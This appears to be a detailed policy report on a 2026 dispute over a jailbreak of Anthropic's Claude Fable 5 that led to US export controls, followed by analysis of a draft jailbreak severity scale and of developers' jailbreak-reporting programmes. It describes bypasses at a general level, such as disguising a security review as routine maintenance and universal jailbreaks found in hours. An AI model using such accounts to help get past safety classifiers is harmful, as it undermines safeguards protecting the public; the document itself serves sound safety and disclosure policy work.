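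Sacks's account is second-hand, because he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. It agrees with Politico's sources that Amodei did not commit to withdrawing the model. However, asking for more time is different from refusing to fix anything, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position had been "no, we're not going to do anything". Both sources may be describing the same calls accurately, because Amodei thought there was little to fix.

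Even so, the officials had a serious argument. Only the safeguards kept ordinary Fable 5 users from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell openly. When someone shows that some restricted work can get past the safeguards, nobody knows at first how much more can. According to Sacks, Anthropic had pressed for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb. The officials were baffled that he would not pause one product while experts investigated a known weakness.

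A voluntary pause would also have hurt Anthropic less than what followed. The company could have kept selling its other models and might have negotiated the paused model's return within days. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". A senior official later spoke of Anthropic's "recklessness", as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

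Officials also rejected the complaint that they had singled out one company, telling Axios that they did not regard other models as the same kind of threat because none had passed the level of Mythos. They said any model at that level would have to go through the administration first.

The letter's legal basis was weaker. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and was "on very shaky legal ground". People who use a model over the internet receive its answers but not the model itself, which makes it harder to argue that the company has exported it. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Officials still support using export controls despite these doubts. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that they can keep AI companies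 in line, as Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic replied on the night of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said the demonstration it had seen identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", which other public models could find without a bypass. The statement did not mention the proof of concept, the part of the report that apparently worried Amazon most. Anthropic disclosed the proof of concept on June 30.

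The company also said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, and that no developer could release a model if one such jailbreak were enough to recall it. The first claim is consistent with UK AISI's testing, which had found even universal jailbreaks in every system tested by the end of 2025.

However, the administration's demand applied only to models as capable as Mythos and, by Sacks's account, let the developer fix the problem instead of recalling the model. OpenAI, for example, put GPT-5.6 on general sale in July after working to mitigate the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. Anthropic's warning would apply more fully if officials demanded a model that nobody could jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials did insist on guardrails nobody could bypass, but the government lifted the controls after a much more modest fix.

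Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said the process should be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts. Its complaint about the process does not depend on whether the bypass was dangerous, because a company that receives no written finding cannot show that its fix works or that the finding is wrong.

### Security executives object

On June 14, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16. According to SC Media, the letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. It also argued that the jailbreak only enabled secure code review, which the signatories did not consider an offensive ability.

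Moussouris explained that defenders need a model to repair a flaw, explain the repair and write a test that confirms it, and a model cannot repair a flaw it has not found. She concluded that the behaviour in the report "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making Fable 5 worse at defence. Attackers, meanwhile, could use foreign and open-weight models that US export controls cannot reach.

The letter is good evidence of what defenders need, because its signatories do defensive work. It is weaker evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not read it, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. Anthropic had also chosen her as its reviewer. An administration source dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which does not address what she wrote about the code.

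Stamos had at least spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute. He told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that the bypass did not let Fable 5 search all of Linux's core code for security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim it did. He said only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. His account limits what Amazon had shown, but it would not have fully reassured officials, because Fable 5 lacks those abilities only while its safeguards hold.

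### Pliny the Liberator's claims

Soon after the launch, and separately from Amazon's report, a hacker known as "Pliny the Liberator" claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts. Anthropic pointed to its classifiers, which keep running even if the model stops refusing.

This is a good rebuttal if Pliny's prompts only made the model more willing to talk, but not if they also produced detailed answers that the classifiers should have stopped. More generally, Anthropic said on June 12 that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had led either to harmless answers or to minor findings that gave no help specific to Mythos. Anthropic was judging its own product, but FAR.AI's July test is consistent with that assessment, since none of its 1,500 attacks was universal on Fable 5. Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards before that test, so it cannot show what worked in June.

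Officials attributed their decision to Amazon and the other companies that called, not to Pliny. The two episodes were easy to confuse because both produced headlines about a jailbroken Fable 5 within a few days. Amazon's finding was better supported because Anthropic reviewed it and confirmed the behaviour.

### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to review the evidence, then trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

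The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it is based on or how well the classifier works on variations of the technique. But if the remaining answers are as vague as Anthropic says, an attacker who keeps retrying will gain little.

Moussouris was partly right about the fix. Contrary to her prediction, Anthropic blocked the behaviour, but the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The added false alarms therefore mostly affect programmers, including those trying to repair their own software.

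The company's position was also awkward because it described the blocked work as routine defence. The looser rule it adopted for Fable 5.1 in September allows much of what Amazon's bypass had unlocked.

Researchers from CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that they agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, without the test results. If the summary is accurate, it also weakens the case for the order, because CAISI praised the earlier safeguards even though Amazon had bypassed them. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, however, and CAISI's reported praise does not establish how large a gap would justify taking a model off the market.

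### Whether other models' results settle the matter

Anthropic's main factual argument is that weaker models could do the same things. In its tests, many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the proof of concept reproduced it, even its own small model, Haiku 4.5.

Amazon and the government had the report and could have checked the claim by giving the same code to the same models. The officials who spoke to Politico, Axios and Fortune disputed how serious the bypass was, but none of them named a result that weaker models had failed to reproduce. Stamos also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

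Still, Anthropic ran the comparison while it was trying to get its most powerful product back on sale. Its account does not give the prompts, the number of attempts or the success rates. Success rates matter because a model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts can "identify" it, but is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. CAISI's reported judgement concerns the strength of the safeguards, not the results of other models, so it does not supply the missing details.

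The tasks were also too easy to show how the models differ. In Anthropic's harder Firefox test, Mythos 5 succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8, so models could get equal results on Amazon's examples and still differ widely on harder targets. To find out whether the bypass was dangerous, testers would need to use it on such targets and compare Fable 5's results with those of the best unrestricted alternative. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe a test of this kind.

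If the comparison is right, removing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from the behaviour Amazon reported, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Michael Aaron Cody similarly argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities remained available. But this does not make the behaviour harmless. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, and someone who shares that worry could take Anthropic's results as a reason to restrict more of them.

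The timing also limits what the comparison can show about the officials' decision. By June 12, Anthropic had made a first check and told officials that other models could do the same, but it reported its fuller results only on June 30, too late for them to use. But officials could have asked the NSA or CAISI to try a few other models before issuing the order. Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days, so waiting one more day for that test would have added little risk unless an attack was already under way.

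None of the officials' accounts mentions such a test. According to The Washington Post, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department what analysis it had done beforehand, whether Fable 5's abilities differed from those of other tools, and what "principled distinctions, if any" it was drawing between advanced models.

On the evidence so far, Anthropic is probably right that this bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic's comparison does not rule out that the technique would have been more harmful on harder targets, which officials had most reason to worry about.

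## Scoring how serious a bypass is, July to November 2026

The June dispute over Claude Fable 5 was largely about how serious one bypass was, and Anthropic and the government had no shared way to measure that. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale to give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing a jailbreak's risk. Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon, whose finding had started the dispute, helped draft the scale, as did Microsoft and Google. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a separate rating system.

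The five levels of the CJS scale are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

### How the draft scale works

A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes. The descriptions below combine the July draft with the shorter version Anthropic published on June 30.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
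|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability (scores 0) | It works on many different targets or types of attack |
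| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential (scores 0) | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) |

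Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak is high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization if only an experienced prompter can carry it out but it produces exploits that a professional hacker could not write.

Reliability counts towards capability gain. If a jailbroken model produces 20 candidate exploits and only one works, the attacker needs expertise to pick it out, and the score drops. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude's false findings likewise meant the attackers had to sort real results from false ones.

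If capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the scorer adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level. Anthropic published the conversion table only as an image, and the accompanying text does not state the cut-offs. The text gives 4 as the top score for capability gain, so the highest possible sum is 16 if the other three axes also go up to 4.

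Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a standard attack on databases, is CJS-0 because any tutorial contains it.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the harm. Suppose every point on any axis triples it. A jailbreak with two more points than another is then nine times as harmful, and the sum is a logarithm of the total harm. Anthropic doesn't say this explicitly, but it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". This reading also explains the special rule for capability gain. If a jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's tools, the added harm is zero, which has no logarithm, so the scale needs a separate rule for that case.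 Breadth needs no such rule, because a technique that works on only one vulnerability can still do some harm.

The sum sets a minimum. The scorer may raise the level if the sum seems to understate the real risk, but may never lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it, and allows others:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. This applies even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
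- The developer has no way to mitigate the jailbreak soon, because it exploits a basic ability of the model.
- The jailbreak combines with other unfixed findings to create a much greater risk.

The draft does not specify whether a scorer can raise a finding that stopped at CJS-0. This matters most for combinations, because a jailbreak that adds nothing on its own could still supply a missing step in a longer attack.

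### Three worked cases

The scores in this table are illustrative, except for the CJS-0 for Log4Shell today, which is Anthropic's. They assume that every axis goes from 0 to 4.

| Case | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret jailbreak finds Log4Shell just before it becomes public | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7, before any increase |
| The same jailbreak finds Log4Shell today | 0 | – | – | – | CJS-0 |
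| Amazon's finding, if weaker models do equally well | 0 | – | – | – | CJS-0 |
| Amazon's finding, if Fable 5 does slightly better | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 4 | 4 to 8 |
| UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April, kept confidential | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| The same jailbreak, posted online | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

If the sums from 1 to 16 fell into four equal bands, a sum of 7 would be CJS-2, 10 would be CJS-3 and 14 would be CJS-4. Equal bands are a guess, and different cut-offs could change these levels.

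**Log4Shell** is a vulnerability that allowed attackers to run almost any code on an affected system. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell has a high capability gain just before the vulnerability was disclosed in December 2021 and none today. Anthropic concludes that a level can change "because the baseline moved" even when the model behaves the same.

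The early case also shows why the scale needs judgement. A jailbreak that finds only Log4Shell scores 0 for breadth, which keeps the sum low even though Log4Shell is one of the most dangerous vulnerabilities ever found. The jailbreak fits Anthropic's first reason for raising a level almost exactly, so a scorer could move it to CJS-4. But the scorer has to know what the jailbreak has found, and someone who tries a technique only on sample code cannot tell whether it would also find a vulnerability as serious as Log4Shell.

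Anthropic reported that weaker models could also do the things described in Amazon's finding. If they do them equally well, the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0.

However, the draft takes reliability into account, and Anthropic's comparison did not include success rates. If Fable 5 succeeded noticeably more often than the alternatives, capability gain might score 1, and the other axes would count. Breadth might also score 1, because the technique worked on several flaws but unlocked only one kind of work. Ease might score 2, because the requests were simple but the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts.

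Discoverability is hard to score because the finding fits the descriptions of both the lowest and highest scores. Amazon was a trusted reporter that kept the details confidential, which scores 0. But presenting a security review as routine maintenance is an obvious thing to try, and easily found techniques get the full score. The draft has no rule for which description takes priority.

A single point of capability gain could therefore move the finding from CJS-0 to the middle of the scale. The draft would probably not have ended the argument in June, but would have narrowed it to whether Fable 5 with the bypass outperforms the best tools attackers already have, which testers can answer.

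UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, so it scores 4 for breadth. It might score 3 for capability gain, because GPT-5.5 was strong at hacking by April's standards but completed the institute's simulated network attack in only 2 of 10 attempts. The 3 for ease is a guess, since UK AISI did not publish how much prompting the finished technique needs.

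The six hours of expert work count only towards discoverability. They are far less than "months of specialist work", but the institute kept the jailbreak confidential, which is enough for a discoverability score of 0. If someone posted the same technique online, its score would rise by four points.

Expert hours measured in one subject also don't apply to another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI needed five hours to obtain help with biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. A scorer who used the biology figure for cyber could badly underestimate how easy a jailbreak is to find.

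### How CVSS and JEF differ

Log4Shell has the maximum CVSS score of 10, but Anthropic gives the minimum CJS score to a jailbreak that finds it today. The scores differ because CJS measures only what a jailbroken model adds for an attacker, while CVSS measures the flaw itself, which is still just as dangerous on an unpatched server.

Neither scale measures how likely an attack is. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes that a risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will cause harm, and works out the consequences. The paper criticises researchers who treat a model's success on hacking tasks as direct evidence of risk. CJS improves on this by scoring what the success adds and how easily attackers could use it. But ease and discoverability are only rough substitutes for data on how often attackers use a technique.

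The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses more than 1,400 kinds of data to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that security teams using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based approach. An equivalent for jailbreaks would require data on real attempts, and only the developers have most of that data.

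Another scale for jailbreaks is older than CJS. 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores techniques from 0 to 10 to rank them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula for its JEF score:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × flexibility + 0.3 × danger)

"Vendors" and "models" measure how many companies and models the technique works on. "Flexibility" measures how well the technique adapts to different subjects, and "danger" measures how dangerous its output is. Each can contribute at most its share of the ten points.

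JEF has no equivalent of capability gain. A technique that makes every company's model repeat a forbidden but widely published recipe could score close to 10 on JEF and still be CJS-0. A jailbreak that works only on the most capable model would lose most of the four points for vendors and models and score little more than 6, even if it gave attackers abilities they could get nowhere else.

The comparison also shows a gap in CJS, whose breadth axis counts hacking tasks and targets but not the number of companies whose models are affected. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models needs five fixes and is more likely to leak before the last one is ready. 0DIN's formula adds points for this, but under the CJS draft scorers would have to use their own judgement to account for it.

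For now, JEF is of little use for grading hacking jailbreaks. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes seven tests that measure how much prohibited content a model produces. They cover subjects such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright, but Thal does not mention hacking. Such tests are also easier to write for a recipe, which can be checked for the right ingredients and temperatures, than for an exploit, which someone has to run to see whether it works.

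### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what attackers already have, and open-weight models keep adding to that. UK AISI estimated in July that these models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months. The Frontier Model Forum had warned in February that today's advanced cyber abilities may become commonplace.

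Safeguards do little to restrict open-weight models. According to Davies, they are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied with nearly every harmful request in tests by Struppek and colleagues. An attacker can therefore use most of an open-weight model's capabilities, which makes it a fair point of comparison.

GPT-5.5 went on sale in April. If open-weight models trail it by six or seven months, they would have caught up in October or November. UK AISI's universal jailbreak, which gets 10 points in the table, could then be rated CJS-0, although it would unlock the same requests. By the same estimate, open-weight models would match Fable 5's original abilities around the end of 2026. These dates are rough, because a model can match another's average result on hacking tests and still trail it on the hardest tasks.

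Anthropic defends the moving baseline by arguing that if many widely available models can find a vulnerability, Fable 5 should be allowed to find and fix it too. Blocking the search would deny help to defenders while attackers used another model. This argument is strong for finding flaws but weaker for writing ransomware, which Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse even if other models will do it. A CJS-0 score therefore does not mean that the developer should leave the jailbreak unfixed.

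Recent attacks support the idea that attackers use whatever is available. On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. A severity scale that ignored open models would overstate how much a jailbreak helps these attackers. But some of them paid for resold access, which suggests that open models did not give them everything they wanted.

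The NCSC also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Much of the current harm thus comes from familiar attacks made faster and cheaper, which a scorer looking only for new kinds of attack would miss. In Mitchell's account of the draft, a technique can also score as severe under CJS if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or money an attack requires.

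More seriously, one developer's weak safeguards could lower the scores of everyone else's jailbreaks. In July, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks cost an estimated $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of another company's model adds less to what attackers can already do, and that company has less reason to fix it. The next company can then compare a jailbreak of its own model with both. Anthropic's draft compares jailbreaks with "publicly deployed resources", but the text leaves unclear whether these include a competitor's jailbroken model.

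Before Anthropic wrote its draft, the industry's Frontier Model Forum had warned of this danger in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It said a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", a gradual increase in the risk that everyone accepts. It also said a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and it left open which baseline to use.

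Scorers could partly solve this problem by publishing the date and the tools used for comparison with each level, as Anthropic does in its Log4Shell example. Readers could then tell whether a jailbreak dropped from CJS-3 to CJS-0 because the developer fixed it or because other models caught up. Scorers could also add a second score against a fixed set of tools, such as those available at the start of 2026, to show whether the total help available to attackers was growing even as each new jailbreak added little.

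### Secret techniques score lower than published ones

Anthropic says that ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly a jailbreak can become a real-world problem. By that reasoning, a secret technique should score lower because fewer people can use it today. This is sensible for a team deciding what to work on first.

The total score works less well as a measure of how much damage a technique could do. A confidential jailbreak held by a trusted tester might score 4 for capability gain, 4 for breadth, 2 for ease and 0 for discoverability. A public trick that gives beginners slight help with a few tasks might score 1, 1, 4 and 4. Both add up to 10. The public trick may be more urgent, but a leak of the confidential jailbreak would be far worse, and coordinated disclosure is meant to let the developer fix it before that happens.

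The confidentiality rule also depends on the reporter's conduct, but someone else can find the same jailbreak during an embargo, as with software flaws. If UK AISI's experts can find one in six hours, a state's hackers may already have found it and have no reason to tell anyone. In that case, the reporter's silence does little to reduce the risk.

If a developer sets rewards or deadlines by CJS level, it could discourage finders from staying silent, because publishing a technique raises its score by up to four points and reporting it privately keeps the score low. The developer could avoid this by basing rewards and deadlines on the score without discoverability.

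CVSS avoids the problem by keeping the availability of attack code out of its base score. CJS could similarly report potential harm and urgency separately. This would also remove the conflict over techniques that are both confidential and easy to find, but officials would have to interpret two numbers instead of one. Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft, so it could still make this kind of change.

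### The Frontier Model Forum's version

On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. According to the article's headline, the system grades capability gains, scope, and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, which correspond closely to the first three CJS axes. The headline omits discoverability, but this is only weak evidence that the Forum dropped that axis, since headlines rarely list every criterion and "easy to deploy" could cover it.

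The clearest change is that the scale is being proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose mandate includes developing standards. Its site lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as its leading companies, and its *Publications* records that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its earlier papers covered subjects such as capability thresholds and incident reporting, not grading individual jailbreaks.

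The Forum's backing gives the idea a wider base than Anthropic's group of partners. OpenAI tests for universal jailbreaks by its own criteria, and a common scale would make its findings easier to compare with Anthropic's. But Forum membership doesn't commit a company to publishing scores or to fixing a CJS-3 jailbreak by a certain date.

None of those six companies makes Grok 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which were among the easiest models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. If only the more careful developers used the scale, most of the scores would be for models where scoring is least needed. The scale could still be useful to governments, because they could apply the same criteria to any company's model.

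### Developers who grade themselves

Under Anthropic's arrangement, the company that receives a report through its programme also judges the report's severity. It has good reason to prefer a low level, since a CJS-4 finding could lead to bad publicity, an expensive fix or, after June, a government order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write from experience as outside testers that developers listen but "contest severity", decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

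Under the rule that judgement can only raise a level, a developer whose scores add up to CJS-3 cannot call the jailbreak CJS-1 because it seems unlikely to cause harm. But the developer also chooses the four scores, and each leaves room for judgement. If it decides that existing tools can do much the same and scores capability gain as 0 instead of 1, the jailbreak becomes CJS-0 without breaking the rule.

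Resilient Cyber compares this with software vendors that maintain their own vulnerability scores, and argues that an independent organisation should own the scale. It favours OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by the summer. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, and so has an interest in recommending it. AIVSS covers more than CJS, including problems such as poisoned training data, and starts with the risks of AI agents.

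Still, the project shows that companies and outsiders can work on a scale together. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as NIST and the NSA. Resilient Cyber's main fear is that every developer and regulator will adopt a different scale, leaving security teams to translate between them. The Forum's proposal reduces that risk among its members, but adds to it if OWASP and governments adopt scales of their own.

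Anthropic responds to the concern about self-grading by saying that CJS is an early draft that it doesn't intend to keep as its own. It says it received feedback from government and industry partners and has asked academia and civil society for more. This answers the complaint that one company is writing the rules, but not who applies them to a particular jailbreak.

Outsiders could do much of the scoring. A finder can measure breadth and ease by repeating the technique on different tasks, and FAR.AI has shown that one organisation can run the same attacks on four companies' models. Capability gain is harder to measure because the scorer needs suitable hacking tasks and the best alternative models. Government testers such as UK AISI and CAISI are well placed to measure it because they already test both safeguards and hacking ability.

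Even if developers keep grading jailbreaks themselves, they could make their grades easier to check. CVSS scores are normally published with the answers that produced them, so a reader who disagrees with an answer can change it and recalculate the score. Developers could likewise publish the four CJS scores and the comparison behind the capability gain, without revealing how the jailbreak works. In June, that would have meant giving the success rates for Fable 5 and each of the weaker models.

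## Where a finder can report a bypass, and on what terms

In late 2026, a finder's options depend on which company makes the model and what kind of harm the jailbreak enables. Anyone can report a Claude Fable 5 jailbreak that enables hacking and publish it later. A finder can earn up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons, but has to accept lasting secrecy. Several other large developers have no suitable channel for either kind of jailbreak.

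### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced a reporting programme for Fable 5 on June 30, the day the government lifted its export controls. The programme runs on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described its terms as much more open than usual. Finders don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic did not pay for reports when the programme opened.

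The programme is for techniques that unlock dangerous hacking tasks. It excludes tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), because Anthropic publishes those itself. The announcement names only Fable 5, so someone who jailbreaks Fable 5.1 or 5.2 would need to ask whether the programme covers those models.

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for biological jailbreaks, but only from people they have accepted in advance. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Participants receive free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers. OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing programme on July 9 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give OpenAI their name,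 affiliation and experience, and those it accepts must sign an NDA.

OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, which mainly covers AI agents that attackers can hijack or that do something harmful. At the March launch, OpenAI (2026) put jailbreaks out of scope, but it may still reward a flaw that leads directly to user harm and that it can fix with specific steps. A jailbreak that produces working exploits might qualify, but the finder cannot know beforehand.

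| Channel | Who can take part | Hacking jailbreaks | Reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Anyone | Yes | None at launch | No NDA; publication once the timing is agreed |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | No | Up to $35,000 | NDA that still applies after a fix |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | No | $50,000, less for partial success | NDA |
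| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Anyone | Only by exception | Case by case | No NDA mentioned at launch |

OpenAI pays far more for flaws in its software than for bypasses of its models' safeguards. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November the company raised its maximum payout for a software flaw to $172,000, including bonuses. Someone who gets the model to write exploits may earn nothing, even though a critical flaw in ChatGPT's software can earn its finder a large sum.

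Looking for a jailbreak can also be expensive. FAR.AI estimated in July that finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by random search would cost more than $14,000 in model fees. Few people can afford that unless a reward, an employer or a grant covers it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a lack of well-paid, legitimate channels is a risk, because a malicious finder may sell the jailbreak instead.

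### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

In August, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google's exclusion is partial. Longpre and colleagues found that its reward programme for AI flaws accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines. Google directs the fourth kind, in which the model produces forbidden content, to other channels.

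Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the channels built into Google's product. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement. A second form, for illegal content, has a field for the law the answer breaks in the user's country. Neither channel has a place to describe the method that produced the answer, so a developer who sees only one bad answer may block that answer and leave the technique working.

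SpaceXAI asks people to email it about problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One unanswered email is weak evidence about how the company treats reports, and its practice may have improved since. But its Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak in FAR.AI's July tests, so the company had a lot to learn from such reports.

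Outside ratings do little to help a finder tell these companies apart. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do take some jailbreak reports, received the same grade. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The grade covers much more than disclosure.

Longpre and colleagues interviewed people who look for AI flaws and found that many had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Even fewer knew of CERT/CC.

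### Legal protection and response times

Anthropic's general bug bounty policy, last changed in May 2026, contains a legal safe harbour and a promise to acknowledge reports within three business days. However, the policy covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks. It gives an email address for reporting jailbreaks, but a finder who uses it cannot be sure that the safe harbour or the promise applies.

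OpenAI's 2024 policy on Bugcrowd, another reporting platform, was clearer on this point. OpenAI did not accept reports about model behaviour there, but its safe harbour covered research on such problems. A company can therefore give legal protection even for findings it won't pay for.

A legal safe harbour doesn't prevent account bans. Anthropic's biology bounty reduces that risk by giving participants separate access for authorised testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no such arrangement in their description of the Fable 5 programme, so a finder should ask about account bans before starting.

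After the June dispute, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, so few reports would qualify. Anthropic set no deadline for fixing less severe jailbreaks. OpenAI promised no response time when it announced its safety and biology bounties.

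Some finders prefer not to give their names. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined, only three, including Anthropic's and CERT/CC's, accept anonymous reports. Anonymity protects finders from retaliation but makes it harder for them to collect a reward.

A finder can speed up the response by stating the exact model version and whether the jailbreak worked on the website, through the programming interface or in another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details, but most forms have no field for them, only one for the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published or is about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question.

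### The case against the current terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to NDAs that never expire. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may not reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent, while Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish everything they submit. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

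In software security, by contrast, an embargo traditionally lasted a few months, and finders could privately tell other affected parties during that time. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's Fable 5 report in June, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid.

The terms also affect what finders can tell governments. Amazon told the White House about its Fable 5 finding within two days of the model's release. A participant in one of the biology bounties who reported a jailbreak to the government without permission would apparently break the agreement, however dangerous the jailbreak was.

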